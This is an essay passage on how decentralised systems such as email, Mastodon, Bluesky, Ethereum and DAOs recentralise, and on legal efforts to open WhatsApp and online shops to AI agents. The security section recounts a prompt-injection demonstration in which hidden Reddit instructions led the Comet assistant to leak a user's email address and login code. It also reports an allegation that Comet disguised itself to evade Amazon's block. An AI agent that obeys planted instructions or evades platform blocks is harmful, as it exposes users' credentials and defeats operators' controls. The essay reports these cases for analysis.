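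Defaults matter because most newcomers accept them. People joining Mastodon used to have to pick a server from a long list, which put many of them off. In 2023 its developers made their own server, mastodon.social, the default in the official app. Joining became easier, and more people joined what was already the largest server.

Federation ought to weaken network effects, since someone on a small server can follow people on a large one. But a small Mastodon server receives only part of the network's traffic, so its users may see a conversation with many of the replies missing. A large operator can also stop federating once most people use its service. Google's chat service exchanged messages with independent servers until 2013, when Google began replacing it with one that did not.

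Voting power, like users, can become concentrated. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) manages money or software on a blockchain through the votes of people who hold its tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that each token usually carries one vote, and that holders can delegate their votes to somebody else. Voting on the blockchain incurs a fee, so many DAOs vote on a central website and record only the result, which the organisers could ignore. Low turnout gives large holders more power. If people vote with only 10% of the tokens, a voter who holds just over 5% of all tokens decides the outcome.

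### A measure of concentration

The number of servers is a poor measure of decentralisation because most servers are tiny. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they judge mergers, squares each operator's share of users and adds up the squares. Suppose 100 people use four servers with 60, 20, 10 and 10 users:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42.

Dividing 1 by the index gives about 2.4, so the network is as concentrated as one with 2.4 servers of equal size. If the ten people on one of the smallest servers each set up their own server, the number of servers rises from four to 13, but the index falls only to 0.411.

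The index also differs between layers. If the two largest servers rent machines from the same cloud company, the index for hosting is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If all four servers look up identities in a single directory, the index for identity is 1, the maximum.

Squaring the shares suits the earlier calendar model, in which large failures were disproportionately bad. If each server fails independently with probability *p*, the variance of the number of victims among *N* users is *p*(1 − *p*)*N*² times the index. If each server has a 1% chance of failure, expected squared harm for the 100 people is 100 if they share one server, about 43 with the four servers above and about 2 if everybody has their own. However, the index leaves out faults that the servers share and how easily users can switch.

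### What researchers have measured

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) looked up which servers received mail for a large set of Internet domains between 2017 and 2021, and used the servers' certificates to identify the companies behind them. By 2021, Google and Microsoft handled mail for more than a third of the popular domains, and the share running their own mail had fallen from about 12% to about 8%. These figures count domains, so a firm with 10,000 mailboxes counts the same as one with two. The upper estimate of 450 million users for Microsoft's November 2026 outage gives a better idea of how many people now depend on one host.

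Email hosting became concentrated, but addresses stayed portable, at least for people with their own domain. A firm that owns its domain can move to another host without having to give its contacts a new address, but someone whose address ends in gmail.com can't, as the father whom Google locked out discovered.

Mastodon's users were concentrated on a small share of its servers early on. In *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) studied thousands of servers and found that the largest 5% had about 91% of the users. Amazon's cloud hosted about 6% of the servers, which had more than 30% of the users. In *Flocking to Mastodon*, He, Zia and colleagues (2023) followed people who left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and found that about 96% of them joined servers in the largest 25%.

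These figures compare groups of servers, and the largest 5% may include a hundred or more separate operators, so they can make Mastodon look more centralised than it is. In 2025 Robert Ricci's website *Are We Decentralized Yet?* put the concentration index for Mastodon and compatible networks below 0.1, equivalent to more than ten servers of equal size. The index for account hosting on Bluesky's network was above 0.9, because the Bluesky company hosted nearly all accounts.

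Users can leave for another host, which gives the company some reason to treat them well. But whoever runs the shared identity directory could refuse to record a move. In September 2025 the company announced a plan to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association. This would remove some of the risk of blocked moves, but it would not persuade users to switch hosts.

Ethereum's record of transactions has thousands of copies, but fewer organisations decide what goes into it. Validators deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, and take turns proposing new blocks of transactions. They lose part of the deposit if they cheat. Many people would rather not run a validator, so they deposit through a service such as Lido. Lido's share of all deposits came close to a third in 2023, which worried people because validators with more than a third can prevent the network from making transactions final.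 By late 2025, Lido's share was about a quarter. Lido spreads the work among dozens of operators, though the holders of its token vote on the rules. Block assembly was much more concentrated, with two specialist firms assembling more than 80% of Ethereum's blocks in October 2024.

In 2022 the research company Chainalysis examined ten large DAOs and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2024) studied how often insiders, such as a project's developers, controlled decisions. In 7.5% of DAOs, insiders on average held enough votes to win, and in 20% they had decided at least one proposal by themselves. These figures are lower bounds, since insiders can vote from accounts that nobody has linked to them. Even so, outsiders may have a real say in many DAOs.

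| System | Layer that stayed open | Layer that concentrated | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Protocol, domain names | Hosting | Two companies served over a third of popular domains in 2021 |
| Mastodon | Code, server rules | Hosting | 5% of servers had about 91% of users in 2019 |
| Bluesky | Feeds, apps | Hosting, identity | Index above 0.9 for hosting in 2025 |
| Ethereum | Copies of the record | Deposits, block assembly | One service had about a quarter of deposits in late 2025 |
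| DAOs | Proposals, record of votes | Voting power | Under 1% of holders had 90% of the votes in 2022 |

Lido's decline suggests that recentralisation is not inevitable. But none of these measurements shows what would have happened under different rules. The best evidence on that comes from places where a government has forced a platform to open.

### Opening WhatsApp by law

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on the largest platforms. The European Commission applied it to WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*. Meta must let other messaging services connect to the two apps free of charge if they ask. The duty began with messages and files between two people, extended to groups after two years, and will cover voice and video calls after four years.

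Suppose Anna uses WhatsApp and Ben uses a smaller app called BirdyChat. Anna first has to turn on third-party chats in her settings. When she writes to Ben, her phone encrypts the message so that only Ben's phone can read it. The companies in between pass on the encrypted text, and they can still see who is writing to whom. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) states that outside apps must use the same level of end-to-end encryption as WhatsApp. In an earlier technical description, Meta asked them to adopt the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp uses, or show that their own method was as secure.

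Meta promised to preserve encryption and its other privacy guarantees "as far as possible". Computing's *WhatsApp announces interoperability with other messaging apps thanks to DMA* presumes from this wording that Meta cannot guarantee encryption for messages to other apps. The more obvious weak points are at the two ends. BirdyChat's software has to decrypt the message to show it to Ben, and Anna has no way to check what else the software does with it. She also relies on BirdyChat to make sure the person using Ben's account is Ben.

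Smaller services have raised such objections too. Signal and Threema, two apps known for strong privacy, both said in 2024 that they would not connect to WhatsApp because they feared having to accept weaker protection. Their refusal suggests that the security worry is more than an excuse for keeping competitors out. It also means that messaging under the DMA's interoperability rules lacks the apps most likely to attract privacy-minded users.

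BirdyChat and Haiket became the first partners in November 2025, more than two years after WhatsApp came under the Act. According to Meta's 2026 compliance summary (Meta, 2026), the connection with BirdyChat had fully launched, Haiket was still in advanced testing, and group chats had launched. Even a clean security record with two small partners would be little evidence of how secure the system would be with fifty.

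The number of partners also doesn't measure how many people use the connection, and the need to opt in probably keeps usage low. If 5% of WhatsApp's European users had turned it on, someone with 40 WhatsApp contacts who moved to BirdyChat could expect to reach two of them. Groups are harder still. Even if half of all users had opted in, independently of one another, and a group needed every member to do so, the chance that nine other people could all join would be about 0.2%.

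An opt-out system would therefore weaken WhatsApp's network effect much more than an opt-in one. It would also let any spammer who got through an outside app reach everyone who had not changed their settings. The law reasonably lets each user decide whether to take part, but that makes the default unusually important.

The European Commission's first review of the Act considered whether to extend the messaging rule to social networks. The WhatsApp experiment is weak evidence for or against doing so, because it shows much more about whether small companies will build a connection than about whether people want one.

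### AI assistants inside WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through a separate interface, which AI companies used to offer assistants that people could message in the app. According to the European Commission (2026), its terms did not restrict general-purpose AI assistants before 15 October 2025. Meta then changed the terms, and from January 2026 its rivals could no longer reach customers this way, while Meta's own assistant remained available.

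The Commission acted under ordinary competition law, which bars dominant companies from abusing their position. On 9 February 2026 it told Meta that the change appeared to break the law and that it might impose temporary measures (AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*, 2026). It later gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms, which must stay in place until the Commission reaches a final decision (European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*).

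An order like this works faster than the DMA's messaging rule because the interface already exists and the assistants have already used it, so Meta only has to let them back in. But Meta could shut out every rival with one change to its terms, and the rivals had to wait for the Commission to act. A small company with a few months of savings might not survive the wait.

### Sending an agent to somebody else's shop

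American law gives AI agents no comparable right of access to online shops, and courts are still deciding whether sending one is legal. The leading case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose optional assistant can shop for the user. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, and that when Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025, Perplexity got round the block within 24 hours. In a letter of 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued four days later, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

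Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Shopping agents could threaten that income, because an agent searching for the cheapest batteries does not need to look at sponsored listings.

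The legal question was whether Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that an earlier decision had held that collecting public web pages does not break the Act. Amazon's customer accounts, however, are behind passwords. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. She relied on a case in which Power Ventures had kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. In her view, the customers' permission did not help Perplexity because Amazon had refused permission. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

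On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Its reasoning depends on how the assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out:

1. The user asks the assistant to buy something.
2. The assistant takes pictures of the browser window on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
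4. The user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Power Ventures' systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The digital rights group EFF had urged the court to reach this conclusion about Perplexity and called it right "as both a legal and technical matter".

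This is a narrow victory for users. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking law and a similar Californian one. It left open claims based on Amazon's terms of service, and suggested that the answer might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to give agents access.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions of powerful agents (MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and on 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law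 (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If the evidence shows that they did, the main reason for the August ruling would disappear.

Muse may already be in a weaker legal position than Comet, because Meta runs it in its own cloud. If later courts keep the distinction, an agent that works through its owner's laptop will be legally safer than one that works from a provider's data centre. That would favour decentralised hosting, although nobody designed the hacking law to do so. It would do less to decentralise control of the agent, since Perplexity still writes Comet's code and runs the model.

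### Are the security objections sound?

Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' passwords. Meta says Muse keeps passwords in secure storage and cannot see them. Even if Meta is right, its cloud would hold what is needed to log in to many people's shopping accounts, much as Drift held tokens for hundreds of companies before thieves stole them.

Comet could also be turned against its user. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The assistant fetched the user's email address and a one-time login code, then posted both as a reply. This was a demonstration by researchers rather than a theft from a customer, but it shows that a product people were using to shop had the lethal trifecta.

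The appeals court found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. It found the other evidence of harm, such as the risk that the assistant would choose a poor price, weak and abstract. The court was deciding whether Amazon needed protection before a trial, so it did not find that shopping agents are safe in general. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how often agents and people place fraudulent or mistaken orders. Amazon could make that comparison only if agents identified themselves, so its demand for identification has some merit.

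Identification becomes a problem when a platform is also allowed to refuse anyone it identifies. Constantin quotes Amazon's spokesperson comparing agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement. A customer could answer that nobody needs the restaurant's agreement to send a friend to collect dinner. Platforms treat an agent that identifies itself like the delivery app, and one that pretends to be a person like the friend. As long as they do, makers of agents have a strong incentive to hide them.

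### Technology, law, or both

Developers who rely on technical workarounds alone tend to lose to a platform determined to block them. In December 2023 the company Beeper released an Android app that exchanged messages with Apple's iMessage by imitating an Apple device. Apple blocked it within days, citing security and privacy. Beeper found workarounds, Apple blocked those too, and Beeper gave up before the end of the month. Perplexity has lasted longer, but it is a well-funded company that can respond to a block overnight. Someone whose home-made assistant stops working has to repair it themselves or switch to a large company's agent, so such contests may push people back towards central providers.

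A legal right can go unused. The DMA gave every messaging company in Europe the right to connect to WhatsApp, and the first two to use it were small. Buterin's call for forced diffusion has the same problem, because a rule that opens a platform can't make anyone build a service worth connecting to it. The DMA also applies only in Europe, and a later parliament could repeal it.

British banking is a more encouraging case. From 2018, regulators made the nine largest banks let customers share account data with outside apps and make payments through them. The banks also had to pay for an organisation that wrote a common technical standard. Outside firms need a licence and identify themselves to the bank, which cannot refuse a licensed firm merely because it competes. By mid-2025 more than 15 million people and businesses were using the system. Reaching that number took seven years, and banking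 was an easier case than shopping in one respect, because a regulator already supervised everyone involved.

The same arrangement could settle much of the dispute between Amazon and the makers of agents. Agents would have to identify themselves, and Amazon could block them only for stated reasons such as fraud. But licences would be easier to get for companies with lawyers than for individuals. A person who writes their own shopping agent would need either an exemption for agents that serve a single user or a licensed company to pass on the agent's requests, and that company would become a new point of control.

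Email has lasted for decades without any law that forces hosts to accept one another's messages. Hosting has become concentrated, and a small operator may struggle to get its messages delivered to Gmail users, but a firm that owns its domain can still leave a bad host in an afternoon. A shared calendar could offer the same freedom with little extra work by giving each group an address on a domain it owns and an export that other programs can read. Most groups might still end up with the same host, but they could leave as long as that host kept exchanging invitations with everyone else.
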